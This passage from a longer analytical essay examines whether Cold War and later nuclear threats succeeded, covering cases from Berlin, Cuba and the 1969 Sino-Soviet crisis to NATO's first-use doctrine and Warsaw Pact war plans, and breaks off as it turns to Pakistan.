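The threat was weak. Downes and Glaser point out that the Soviet Union had much less at stake than its targets and could not yet reach them with nuclear weapons. Historians with access to Soviet records have confirmed that it was a bluff. Eden told Parliament that he had at first thought of sending the letter back. That proves little, since a prime minister would hardly admit to being frightened, but records from before the letter show that the cabinet was already worried about money. The letters may still have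 had an indirect effect if they gave the United States another reason to want the war over quickly.

### Berlin, 1958 and 1961

American, British and French troops were stationed in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that they leave within six months. He dropped that deadline but renewed the demand in 1961, and both times the Western troops stayed.

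The Soviet Union spoke of using nuclear weapons only in retaliation. Downes and Glaser still count both demands as nuclear compellent threats, partly because nuclear tests and missile deployments accompanied them. They also argue that a state can threaten nuclear war without threatening to start it. If the Soviet Union had let East Germany close the roads to Berlin, the Western powers could not have held the city for long with conventional forces. They would have had to choose between losing it and using nuclear weapons first, and Khrushchev was promising to retaliate if they did.

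Khrushchev did little to make this danger seem close. He let deadlines pass, followed demands with concessions, and never signed the separate peace treaty with East Germany that would have forced the question of access. American officials concluded that the threat was not very credible. The superiority theory can also explain the result, since the United States had far more nuclear weapons, but that advantage had not stopped Khrushchev from starting either crisis.

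Downes and Glaser report that authoritative histories offer little support for the argument that Soviet pressure on Berlin led West Germany to give up the idea of having its own nuclear weapons. The Berlin Wall is a better example of a Soviet gain. East Germany began building it in August 1961 and so ended the flight of its citizens to the West, which had been one of the main Soviet worries about the city. This may be why some lists of crises record 1961 as a Soviet victory. But the wall stood on East German territory and did not require the Western powers to do anything. They tolerated it and refused Khrushchev's demands.

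### Cuba, 1962

The American nuclear alert in the Cuban missile crisis probably came too late to influence the first Soviet decision to withdraw the missiles. American forces went on alert on the night of 24 October. According to Downes and Glaser, Khrushchev had decided by the next morning that keeping the missiles in Cuba would mean war, and news of the alert had not yet reached Moscow. He expected an American invasion of Cuba and believed that the fighting would become nuclear.

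The alert may have affected the terms. When the news arrived, Khrushchev sent a letter offering to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. As days passed without an attack, he grew bolder and sent a second letter, which also asked the United States to remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy agreed to both. Preble and Ruiz write that McGeorge Bundy warned that trading away the Jupiters would destroy the allies' trust in American protection. Kennedy thought most people would consider it "a very fair trade", and sent his brother Robert to offer it privately to the Soviet ambassador. The administration hid the bargain for years, even from Vice President Lyndon Johnson. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, who did not know about it, later said that American nuclear superiority had made the Soviet Union back off. Testimony like Dillon's helped establish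 the belief that the United States had won simply by standing firm.

Khrushchev wrote in a note on a letter to Fidel Castro that the operation had achieved its goal by extracting a promise from the United States not to invade Cuba. This was partly an excuse, since the missiles were also meant to improve the Soviet position in the nuclear balance. But Kyle Beardsley, in Trager and colleagues, points out that if the story begins before the missiles arrived, the Soviet Union looks like the challenger. On that reading, it gained the removal of the Jupiter missiles from Turkey and an assurance for Castro.

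Records quoted by Preble and Ruiz show that Kennedy was also afraid of the Soviet weapons. On 16 October, the first day of discussions, he asked what difference the missiles in Cuba made, since the Soviet Union already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". After the crisis he told the defence secretary that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been a substantial deterrent. American superiority evidently did not make Kennedy feel safe, though Khrushchev may have been more afraid.

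The fear of losing control was justified. On 27 October American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. According to Preble and Ruiz, its captain thought war had begun and ordered the crew to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused to consent, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew what was happening.

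The withdrawal may have had causes other than nuclear fear. The United States could have overrun Cuba with conventional forces, and the Jupiter trade made retreat easier. Preble and Ruiz argue that the Soviet plan might have collapsed anyway because it was so badly organised. The expedition lacked maps and interpreters, and its camouflage nets matched Russian foliage. Even so, both leaders made concessions largely because they thought a war over Cuba would turn nuclear. That supports the idea of brinkmanship better than the idea that the side with more weapons can dictate the result.

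### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty soldiers. A larger clash followed on 15 March. Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, seems to have meant the attack as a limited warning and then ordered the troops to stop. Soviet leaders feared that a much bigger offensive was coming.

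Their first nuclear signals were probably meant to deter, though such signals are hard to read. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Soviet Union put its missile forces in the Far East on higher alert for several days in March. A government may raise its alert level to prepare an attack, to show how serious a dispute is, or to protect its weapons from attack. The military newspaper *Red Star* also threatened China with "crushing nuclear retaliation".

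The Soviet Union then also wanted China to resume talks about the border. In June, its bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities. The following month, China turned down a Soviet proposal for high-level meetings. Downes and Glaser think the June threat failed because Mao did not believe the Soviet Union cared much about the border, and because Soviet officials would not acknowledge their threats in public.

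The August threat was much more obvious. Soviet diplomats began asking foreign governments and communist parties how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Preble and Ruiz quote an American record of one such conversation. Over lunch in Washington on 18 August, Boris Davydov, a Soviet intelligence officer posing as a diplomat, asked a State Department analyst what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Davydov argued that this would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and that China would not dare to hit back. Henry Kissinger noted that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly".

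On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters about the Soviet enquiries. China's leaders reacted the same day, according to the Chinese evidence that Downes and Glaser collect. The Communist Party put Premier Zhou Enlai in charge of evacuating people and industry from the big cities, and the next day it ordered a general mobilisation in the border provinces. Mao warned that a single atomic bomb could kill the whole leadership if it stayed together in Beijing.

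In early September Mao agreed to a high-level meeting, and on 11 September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou at Beijing airport. Zhou said that China would treat an attack on its nuclear facilities as war and would "fight to the end". China still insisted that the Soviet Union recognise the existing border as the product of unequal treaties before border talks. On 16 September Victor Louis, a journalist whom the CIA considered a Soviet agent, wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear weapons were aimed at China's nuclear facilities. China tested two nuclear weapons later that month and kept preparing for a surprise attack. On 7 October it dropped its condition and agreed to talks, which opened on 20 October.

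This case is the best evidence that a nuclear threat can change non-nuclear conduct. China noticed the threat, believed it, took expensive precautions and then did what the Soviet Union had asked. The sequence is also better explained by the threat than by a general fear of Soviet power. Before early August, Zhou had told a Pakistani visitor that China feared a pre-emptive attack and would answer with a war that would "know no boundaries", yet China kept refusing to talk until the danger seemed much closer.

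Another explanation, from the political scientist Hyun-Binn Cho, is that Romanian diplomats had told China that President Nixon wanted better relations, and Chinese analysts thought talks with Moscow would help bring the United States closer. Downes and Glaser reply that Cho has no direct evidence from Mao or his inner circle, and that Nixon's message does not appear in the Chinese notes of the key meeting with the Romanians. Cho accepts that the August threat had an immediate effect in Beijing. The prospect of better relations with the United States may have made talks more attractive, but it does not explain why China was evacuating its cities.

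The larger doubt is how much the Soviet Union gained. Sechser and Fuhrmann stress that China stonewalled once the talks began. Downes and Glaser answer that the threat was meant only to restart the talks and that the Soviet Union stopped making nuclear threats in October. They are right that the threat achieved its immediate purpose, but the Soviet Union obtained only a meeting. China lost some pride by agreeing to it but no territory, and the Soviet Union made most of the concessions that followed.

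### Nixon's alert, October 1969

While China was preparing for war, the United States tried a nuclear threat of its own. Nixon had written privately to Ho Chi Minh, the leader of North Vietnam, threatening "measures of great consequence and force" unless peace talks made a breakthrough by 1 November. Ho refused. Nixon then ordered a nuclear alert that lasted from 13 to 30 October, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to settle.

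The military suspended training flights, kept more bombers ready and flew B-52s with nuclear weapons in circles over the polar ice. The alert had to be visible to Soviet intelligence but not to the American public. Downes and Glaser say this made it so limited that it looked like a bluff. Nobody clearly connected it to Vietnam either, so Soviet leaders had to guess its purpose. They could even have taken it as a warning not to attack China, a possibility Nixon and Kissinger apparently overlooked.

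The Soviet Union did not bring about a settlement, and the war went on. A clearer message might also have failed, since North Vietnam depended on Soviet weapons but did not take orders from Moscow. Because Soviet leaders could not tell what the United States wanted, the case provides almost no evidence about whether a well-understood threat would have worked. It shows that governments can run nuclear risks without gaining any bargaining advantage.

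### One success in eight

Two of the three successes that Downes and Glaser count are poor guides to whether nuclear threats can change non-nuclear conduct. Japan had just seen an atomic bomb destroy a city, so Truman did not have to persuade anyone that the United States would use one. In Cuba, Kennedy was trying to remove nuclear weapons that could strike American cities, so the disputed conduct was itself nuclear. Without these two cases, one of the eight remaining threats succeeded, the Soviet threat to China in August 1969.

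This figure could easily change if a few cases were judged differently. If China's return to the talks was too small a concession to count, there were no successes. If the Soviet letters are credited with ending the Suez war, there were two successes, or 25 percent. Dropping the two borderline cases, Nixon's alert and the note to Egypt, leaves one success in six.

Even if everyone agreed on the coding, eight cases would leave a great deal of uncertainty about how often nuclear threats work. If each threat had the same chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would run from less than 1 percent to about 53 percent. If threats worked 40 percent of the time, about one in every nine sets of eight would produce at most one success. If they worked 80 percent of the time, fewer than one set in 10,000 would. The cases are therefore strong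 evidence against the idea that nuclear threats usually succeed, but they cannot show whether such threats almost never work or work fairly often.

The eight threats are not independent, either. The Soviet Union made five of them, three under Khrushchev. The two Berlin threats shared one demand and the two threats to China shared another, so the eight threats involved only six disputes.

A nuclear threat should favour the threatener most when it is clear, concerns something vital to the threatener, and is made against a country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. The list also has no case that meets all of these conditions. Of the eight, Japan in 1945 comes closest, but the attack on Hiroshima makes it unlike any later case.

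### Did a nuclear threat end the Korean War?

The Korean War would be an important addition to the successful cases. Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and the two sides signed an armistice that July. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later said that China accepted the armistice because of American nuclear threats.

Downes and Glaser leave the case out because they found no nuclear threat in it. They report that none of the accounts of how the United States delivered one survives scrutiny. In the best-known account, Dulles asked India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, in May 1953 to pass a warning to Beijing. Nehru denied passing it on.

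The timing also casts doubt on Eisenhower's claim. The main obstacle to an armistice was what to do with prisoners who did not want to go home. Joseph Stalin, who had been content to let the war continue, died on 5 March, and the new Soviet leaders decided within weeks to seek an end to it. On 30 March Zhou Enlai proposed handing the unwilling prisoners to a neutral state. This was the decisive concession, and it came almost two months before the warning to Nehru.

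It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that American nuclear weapons influenced Chinese leaders. They knew that the United States had the weapons, and Truman had said in November 1950 that their use was under consideration. They may have worried that Eisenhower would be less patient, and the negotiators did not settle the last details until June. But any such influence would have come from American possession of the weapons, or from general fear, rather than from an explicit threat. Even if Korea counted as a success, explicit threats would have succeeded in only two of nine cases.

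### Threats meant to deter

Two of the deterrent threats that Downes and Glaser leave out concerned Taiwan. The Nationalist government had moved there after losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, but it still held several small islands just off the mainland coast, including Quemoy and Matsu.

China began shelling Quemoy in September 1954. In January 1955 it captured a smaller island, Yijiangshan, and the Nationalists soon abandoned the nearby Dachen Islands. In March Eisenhower said publicly that the United States could use tactical nuclear weapons against military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". China did not invade Quemoy or Matsu, and in April Zhou offered to negotiate.

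It is doubtful whether China was planning to seize those islands, so this may not be the successful deterrence it looks like. Later Chinese accounts suggest that Mao mainly wanted to keep the Taiwan question alive and to discourage an American alliance with the Nationalists. China also lacked the navy and air force to invade Taiwan itself. The crisis did lasting harm to the United States, because China's leaders decided that winter to build their own bomb.

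In August 1958 China began shelling Quemoy again, this time heavily enough to threaten its supplies. The United States sent aircraft carriers and provided howitzers that could fire nuclear shells. But American warships escorted supply convoys most of the way to the island, and Nationalist pilots with new American missiles won air battles. The blockade failed, and in October China reduced the shelling to alternate days. Mao apparently now preferred to leave Quemoy in Nationalist hands, since it tied Taiwan to the mainland. The nuclear danger probably made both sides more careful, but the convoys are enough to explain why the island held out.

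The nuclear alert of October 1973 came near the end of the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire, and President Anwar Sadat asked the United States and the Soviet Union to send troops. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote that if the United States would not join in, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone. That night the American government put its forces, including nuclear forces, on higher alert. The Soviet Union sent no troops.

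The United States also sent Sadat the note that appears on Downes and Glaser's list. It asked him to consider what would happen to Egypt if "the two great nuclear countries" confronted each other there. Sadat dropped his request for American and Soviet troops and accepted a UN force without them. Egypt gave up little by this, because what he needed was a halt to the Israeli advance. The Soviet official Victor Israelyan later reported, at second hand, that Sadat dismissed the alert as "cheap blackmail".

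The American alert could have stopped a Soviet intervention only if the Soviet Union was planning one. American officials had some reason to fear that it was, because it had put airborne divisions on alert. But Brezhnev may only have wanted the United States to restrain Israel, which it did, and Sadat changed his mind about inviting Soviet troops. The alert may have helped prevent an intervention, but within a day the Soviet Union had lost much of its reason to intervene.

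The American warning to Iraq in 1991 allows a more direct comparison, because one letter warned against three kinds of conduct. In a letter dated 5 January, shortly before the war over Kuwait began, President George H. W. Bush told Saddam Hussein that the United States would not tolerate chemical or biological attacks or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields. Bush added that Saddam would be directly responsible for terrorism against any member of the American-led coalition. Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for such acts. The letter did not mention nuclear weapons. Secretary of State James Baker presented it to the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva on 9 January. Aziz read it and refused to accept it.

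Iraq then did two of the three things. Its forces set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, mostly as the coalition drove Iraq out in February. Iraqi agents also tried to bomb American targets in Jakarta and Manila, but both attacks failed. Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons against the coalition or Israel, although it had chemical weapons and had used them often in its war with Iran in the 1980s.

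Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that a chemical attack could bring nuclear retaliation, although Bush had privately decided against it. Aziz and other Iraqi officials said after the war that fear of nuclear retaliation had held them back. Their statements are evidence for deterrence, but they also gave Iraq a respectable reason for not using weapons that might have achieved little. Coalition troops had protective equipment, air attacks had disrupted Iraqi command, and the ground war lasted only about 100 hours. The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, so Saddam never had to decide whether to use chemical weapons to save the regime.

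The three outcomes fit the view that a nuclear threat is easier to believe when the forbidden act is itself an attack with weapons of mass destruction. Saddam could reasonably doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons over burning oil wells, and it did not use them when Iraq burned the wells despite the letter's warning. But Iraq also had more to gain from withholding chemical weapons, which kept the war limited, than from sparing oil fields it was about to lose. Both explanations fit what happened, so the case is not evidence for one over the other.

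## NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first against a Soviet invasion

The longest attempt to deter a non-nuclear act with nuclear weapons was NATO's plan for defending Western Europe. When the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded the alliance in 1949, most of their military planners believed that the Soviet Union had far stronger conventional forces. *NATO Strategy Documents 1949-1969*, by the historian Gregory Pedlow, describes how the members set a goal in February 1952 of 96 divisions to close the gap, almost half of them ready to fight at once, but soon found that they could not afford it. Nuclear weapons looked cheaper, so NATO planned to use them even if the Soviet Union attacked with only conventional forces.

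NATO's members were at first reluctant to mention nuclear weapons in writing. In December 1949, after the Danish defence minister objected to a reference to the atomic bomb, the ministers replaced it with "all types of weapons, without exception" and agreed that their position had not changed. It was also unclear whether nuclear weapons would reduce the number of soldiers NATO needed. General Matthew Ridgway, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, concluded in 1953 that a nuclear war would require more troops, because so many would die. His successor reexamined the question, and by the end of 1954 NATO had approved planning for the use of nuclear weapons from the start of a war.

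### The strategy of the 1950s

NATO set out the full strategy in May 1957 in MC 14/2, the *Overall Strategic Concept for the Defense of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*. Its planners thought that Soviet leaders feared nuclear war too much to start a general war deliberately. But they thought one might grow out of a smaller operation or a misunderstanding, and that the Soviet Union might then hold back its nuclear weapons. Since NATO expected to lose Europe quickly in a conventional war, it planned to use its own nuclear weapons at once, "whether or not the Soviets employ nuclear weapons", against both the Soviet Union and the armies on the battlefield. The planners expected the most violent phase to last no more than thirty days.

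Under this strategy, usually called massive retaliation, NATO's troops were supposed to deal with raids and local attacks without nuclear weapons if possible. If Soviet forces joined such a fight and tried to widen or prolong it, NATO would use all its forces, including nuclear weapons. The planners declared that NATO had no concept of limited war with the Soviet Union. The Dutch representative thought this too categorical and approved the document only after reserving the right to reopen the point.

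The threat was easiest to believe while Soviet weapons could hardly reach the United States. Soviet long-range bombers made the country more vulnerable in the mid-1950s, and the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 showed that Soviet rockets would soon be able to reach it too. European leaders began to fear that the French president, Charles de Gaulle, was right to say that "No U.S. President will exchange Chicago for Lyon." In May 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the allies that NATO could no longer expect to escape nuclear retaliation if it used nuclear weapons first.

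The formula for critical risk illustrates the problem, here with invented numbers. Suppose an American president values the existing situation at 0, the loss of West Germany at −100 and general nuclear war at −900. The highest risk of general war worth running to save West Germany is then 100/900, or about 11 percent. If the president thinks even a small nuclear strike has a 50 percent chance of leading to general war, giving up West Germany is better than ordering the strike. A West German chancellor who valued general war the same but the loss of West Germany at −800 could accept a risk of up to 89 percent, but West Germany had no nuclear weapons of its own.

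### Flexible response

McNamara wanted stronger conventional forces and more choices between surrender and all-out nuclear war. France opposed any move away from massive retaliation, and the other members agreed on a new strategy only after France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. They adopted it in December 1967, and NATO (1968) issued the final text as MC 14/3. It became known as flexible response, and provided for three kinds of military action:

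| Response | What NATO would do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Direct defence | Fight at the level the attacker had chosen, with conventional forces and any nuclear weapons that leaders had authorised | Stop the attacker from taking what it wanted |
| Deliberate escalation | Widen the conventional war, explode nuclear weapons as a demonstration, or strike selected military targets | Raise the cost and make general nuclear war look closer |
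| General nuclear response | Launch massive strikes on nuclear forces, other military targets and, if required, cities | Deter or answer a major nuclear attack |

NATO would begin with direct defence against anything short of a major nuclear attack, and escalate if that failed. The ministers did not fix the point at which they would use nuclear weapons. They wanted the Soviet Union to be unable to predict NATO's response but sure that any attack would carry an unacceptable risk.

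Three kinds of forces supported the strategy. Conventional forces stood as close to the front as possible. Short-range nuclear weapons, including artillery shells, bombs and missiles, were placed behind them and often in the same units. By the late 1960s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear warheads in Europe. Long-range American bombers and missiles and the British nuclear force were the last resort.

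The president of the United States controlled the release of American warheads, including those meant for allied aircraft and missiles. At Athens in 1962, NATO's members had agreed on rules for consulting one another about using nuclear weapons. They expected almost no time to consult after a Soviet nuclear attack, but probably enough after a full-scale conventional one. If a smaller attack threatened to overwhelm the defenders, they would have to consult in NATO's council before deciding to use nuclear weapons. The allies could give their views under these rules but could not bind the president, so the rules did not remove de Gaulle's doubt.

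Flexible response was a form of brinkmanship. A few nuclear explosions might not stop a Soviet army, but they were meant to show Soviet leaders that the war was escalating towards general nuclear war. If those leaders valued the conquest of West Germany at 100, general nuclear war at −900 and staying at home at 0, their critical risk, above which an attack would not be worthwhile, would be 100/1,000, or 10 percent. Even if they were certain to win the conventional battle, a one-in-four chance that NATO would use nuclear weapons and a one-in-two chance that this would lead to general war would produce a combined risk of 12.5 percent, which is too high to justify attacking. NATO could therefore deter an invasion with a threat that it would probably not carry out.

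American troops and weapons near the front made that chance harder to dismiss. An invading army would have to kill American soldiers, which would make it much harder for a president to stay out or give in. If losing both the soldiers and West Germany were worth −300, the president's critical risk would rise from 11 to 33 percent. That is still below the 50 percent in the example, so the troops alone could not make deliberate nuclear use a sensible choice. But an advancing army would also threaten to capture or destroy the short-range nuclear weapons, putting NATO under pressure to use them before it lost them. Soviet leaders had to consider what people might do under that pressure if they were frightened and poorly informed.

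The alliance tried to strengthen this link again in December 1979, when it decided to place 572 American medium-range missiles in Western Europe unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Some officials described the deployment as a response to the new Soviet SS-20 missiles. Others argued that, with or without SS-20s, weapons able to hit the Soviet Union from Western Europe would make a European war more likely to reach Soviet territory.

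### Declared doctrine and American practice

In *Nuclear Statecraft*, Francis Gavin, the historian who criticised the statistical studies of nuclear crises, doubts that flexible response changed American policy as much as the documents suggest (discussed in Hymans, Long and colleagues 2013, *H-Diplo Roundtable Review*). Gavin found that the Kennedy administration worried about the dollars it was spending to keep troops in Europe and never committed to a serious conventional defence of NATO. Like Eisenhower, Kennedy relied on plans to use nuclear weapons first, including against Soviet nuclear forces. Hymans describes the celebrated change of doctrine as almost entirely rhetorical.

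Pedlow shows that during the Berlin crisis of 1958–62, NATO prepared plans for operations by one to four divisions and for a few small nuclear explosions to demonstrate its determination. It was planning for limited nuclear use five years before it adopted a strategy that provided for it.

McNamara wrote in 1983 that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and that he believed they had accepted the advice. He was campaigning against first use by the time he gave this recollection, which is hard to reconcile with Gavin's findings about how much the administration depended on the threat. But a president may rely on a threat without intending to carry it out. Soviet leaders could see the warheads, the exercises and many of the plans, but could not know what a president had privately decided. If McNamara was right, any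 deterrent effect in the 1960s came from a threat that US leaders did not intend to carry out if deterrence failed.

Austin Long, one of the reviewers, argues that every Cold War president thought protecting NATO required a believable threat to use nuclear weapons. James Schlesinger, defence secretary in the mid-1970s, therefore pressed for missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. His reasoning matched Kroenig's argument for superiority, that an American president could accept a higher risk of nuclear war if a first strike could greatly reduce the damage from retaliation. Schlesinger's effort shows that American officials took the credibility problem seriously long after flexible response was supposed to have dealt with it.

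### The dispute over renouncing first use

In spring 1982 McNamara and three other former officials, McGeorge Bundy, the diplomat George Kennan and the arms negotiator Gerard Smith, proposed that NATO consider giving up the threat. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, "Nuclear Weapons and the Atlantic Alliance", they asked for a careful study of a policy under which NATO would use nuclear weapons only if an aggressor had used them first. The Reagan Library holds the essay and their covering letter to President Ronald Reagan in its folder *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)*.

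They argued mainly that nobody had given a persuasive reason to expect a nuclear war to stay limited. The only clear barrier to general nuclear war was the one between conventional and nuclear weapons, and NATO was planning to cross it. The threat was also becoming less believable and dividing the allies. When American officials tried to make it more convincing by discussing limited nuclear war, Europeans became more afraid that the United States would fight one on their territory.

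Bundy and his co-authors would have kept American nuclear protection for West Germany, so the United States would still answer a nuclear attack there with nuclear weapons. NATO would need stronger conventional forces, which they thought it could afford. It would need fewer new nuclear weapons, because it would no longer have to appear ready to fight and win a nuclear war at every level. They considered having NATO rule out only the early use of nuclear weapons and keep them in case of final conventional defeat, but rejected this compromise because exceptions tend to become rules.

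Four West Germans objected in the summer issue: the foreign-policy scholar Karl Kaiser, the retired general Franz-Josef Schulze, and two politicians from rival parties, the Social Democrat Georg Leber and the Christian Democrat Alois Mertes. In March 1983 Leber and Mertes also put their case to the American Catholic bishops in a letter, which appeared in Crisis Magazine as *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops*.

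The West Germans wanted to prevent any war, even a conventional one, because it would be fought on their soil and could destroy their country. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring NATO's Flexible Response*, Schulze argued that if NATO renounced first use, Soviet leaders could attack without risking their own country's existence, which "makes the conventional war more calculable for them". The United States would also escape the decisive nuclear risk, while Europe would still bear the risk of conventional war. Schulze thought the alliance depended on sharing risks as equally as possible.

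In the earlier example, if a pledge cut the chance that NATO would use nuclear weapons from one in four to one in ten, the combined risk of general war would fall from 12.5 to 5 percent. An attack certain to win the conventional battle would then be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900, or 50, and Schulze's fear would be justified. But the four Americans wanted conventional forces strong enough to make a Soviet victory uncertain. If the attack had only an even chance of breaking through, it would be worth 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 900, or 2.5, even if failure brought no losses. If the Soviet Union would lose more than about 5 from a failed attack, attacking would again be a bad choice. The dispute therefore depended heavily on whether NATO would pay for those forces, and on how strong the two sides already were.

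Each side's argument also had a weakness. The Americans conceded that no pledge could guarantee that a large conventional war would stay conventional. The remaining nuclear danger partly answers Schulze's objection, but it also means that the pledge would have protected Europe from nuclear war less than it seemed to. The West Germans were relying on an American threat that would probably devastate West Germany if carried out. Their position makes sense if the threat was nearly certain to prevent war, but much less sense if it might fail.

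NATO did not renounce first use. It kept flexible response until 1991, and Pakistan later adopted similar reasoning against India's larger army.

### The Warsaw Pact's plans

The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe. Documents from its former allies in the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact give some idea of whether it meant to. The evidence is incomplete because Russia has kept many of its military records closed.

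The most detailed war plan to emerge is a Czechoslovak one from 1964. Soviet commanders issued the instructions for it and approved it, according to Petr Luňák's *Planning for Nuclear War*. The plan assumed that NATO would start the war with a massive nuclear strike. Czechoslovak troops would then advance through southern West Germany, cross the Rhine, reach the Besançon area in eastern France by the seventh or eighth day and continue towards Lyon. Warsaw Pact planners believed that nuclear strikes would open the way for ground troops to seize territory in the usual way.

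Such ambitions were fairly new. In the early 1950s Czechoslovak exercises dealt mainly with defending the country, and a Polish war plan of 1951 was also defensive. According to Karel Kaplan, a historian who had worked in the Czechoslovak party archives, Stalin told Eastern European leaders in January 1951 to prepare to occupy Western Europe. Kaplan's account, which the National Security Archive reproduces, came from one participant, the Czechoslovak defence minister. Stalin may have said this, but the surviving plans from that time do not show anyone preparing for such an occupation.

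The National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005) summarises the findings from a collection of 193 Warsaw Pact documents, which covers a longer period. From the 1960s the Warsaw Pact planned to attack deep into Western Europe, and its planners expected a conventional war to become nuclear. They also planned to use nuclear weapons first if they thought NATO was about to. The political leaders kept the decision for themselves and never tried to carry out the plans.

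These records are good evidence that Soviet and Eastern European officers took NATO's nuclear weapons seriously. Luňák reports that Warsaw Pact exercises in the years after 1964 assumed nuclear use by the third day at the latest, and often from the beginning. Soviet-bloc spies also had extensive access to NATO's secret plans. The other side therefore noticed the threat and thought NATO might well carry it out, which was not true of several other Cold War threats.

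The same records suggest that NATO would have had great trouble controlling escalation. The Czechoslovak defence minister, Bohumír Lomský, dismissed Western ideas about limiting nuclear war as "false speculative theories". He said the whole Warsaw Pact would respond to any Western use of nuclear weapons with a massive nuclear offensive. A demonstration explosion intended to make Soviet leaders pause might therefore have started a general war. NATO leaders would have had even less reason to fire first if they had known this, but Soviet leaders who expected a general war had more reason not to invade.

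Fear of a NATO strike also gave the Warsaw Pact a motive to strike first in a crisis. Its planners read NATO's defensive plans as preparations for aggression, partly because of Germany's surprise attack in 1941 and partly because of their ideological belief that capitalist states were hostile. NATO's posture did not create those beliefs, but its plans for early nuclear use must have made them harder to correct. The threat may have reduced the risk of a deliberate invasion but raised the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

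The archives do not contain evidence that would settle whether deterrence worked, such as a record of Soviet leaders considering an invasion and rejecting it because of nuclear weapons. The 1964 plan does not show that they wanted to invade, because armies plan offensives for wars their governments do not want, and the plan assumed that NATO would attack first. There is more evidence that some Eastern European leaders dreaded the war they were preparing for. When Poland opened its files, its analysts concluded that NATO's retaliation would have destroyed Warsaw and 40 other Polish cities and towns, according to The Washington Times (2006). One Polish leader said that nobody should expect to be drinking coffee in Paris five or six days into a nuclear war.

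### Was NATO really too weak?

The threat of first use rested on the belief that a Soviet conventional attack would succeed. Officials and scholars began to question this in the 1960s, when analysts in McNamara's Pentagon found that the usual count of 175 Soviet divisions was misleading, because many were badly undermanned and a Soviet division was much smaller than an American one. In 1982 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that NATO had a good chance of stopping a quick Soviet victory in central Europe. Eliot Cohen, a specialist in military affairs, answered in 1988 that optimists like Mearsheimer relied on favourable assumptions about warning time and how the allies would behave. Bundy and his co-authors wrote that nobody really knew what a conventional defence would require.

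The Warsaw Pact documents partly support the optimists. Eastern planners thought the military balance was much more favourable to the West than Western governments did, and from the late 1970s they worried increasingly about NATO's technology. Military staffs on both sides had reasons to exaggerate the enemy's strength, so this pessimism does not prove that NATO could have won. But deterrence depends on what the potential attacker believes, and by the 1980s Soviet leaders had reason to doubt that an invasion would succeed even if nuclear weapons were not used. The nuclear threat probably mattered more in the 1950s and early 1960s, when, according to Luňák, Soviet conventional forces were still superior.

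### What the absence of an invasion shows

As Schelling pointed out, nobody can be sure that NATO deterred an invasion, because Soviet leaders may never have wanted one. Even if they did, NATO's armies or the difficulty of occupying Western Europe may have held them back more than NATO's nuclear weapons did.

Comparing NATO members with other countries gives a little evidence about whether the nuclear threat prevented an invasion. The Soviet Union sent its army into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, so it was evidently willing to use large forces where it did not expect to fight the United States. NATO had not promised to defend either country, but both belonged to the Soviet bloc, and the invasions were meant to keep them there. Finland, Sweden, Austria and Yugoslavia are a better comparison because they were outside both alliances. None had a formal American nuclear guarantee,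 yet the Soviet Union did not invade any of them after it had settled its borders and withdrawn from Austria in 1955. They were less valuable targets than West Germany, and an attack on one might still have led to a wider war. Even so, their experience makes it harder to assume that only NATO's nuclear threat prevented a Soviet invasion.

If the threat did work, it had unusually favourable conditions. An invasion of West Germany would have required hundreds of thousands of soldiers to cross a known border, so NATO would have had no doubt about what was happening or who was responsible. The Soviet Union could comply by leaving its army where it was. West Germany's survival was at stake, and American soldiers were stationed in the path of an invasion.

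NATO expected the threat to work less well against smaller acts. In MC 14/3, its planners judged that harassment, a blockade of Berlin or other political and military pressure was more probable than a major attack. They wanted conventional forces to deter such lesser aggression. McNamara likewise expected the Soviet Union to probe for weak spots. The Berlin crises showed that it was willing to do so while thousands of nuclear weapons were in Europe.

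## Pakistan's first-use posture and Indian military action

Like NATO in the 1950s, Pakistan faces an opponent with a larger army and threatens to use nuclear weapons first if it is losing. But India's actions against Pakistan since 1998 have mostly been raids, air strikes and threats of invasion. NATO expected its own nuclear threat to be less effective at deterring such lesser acts. India has also had stronger reasons to act than the Soviet Union had, because militants it accuses Pakistan of supporting have repeatedly killed Indians. The two countries have had six crises since both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

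### Red lines and short-range missiles

India has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, though it reserves the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with them. Pakistan has never made such a pledge. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) describes Pakistan's doctrine as deliberately ambiguous. When President Asif Ali Zardari seemed to endorse no first use in 2008, the military objected.

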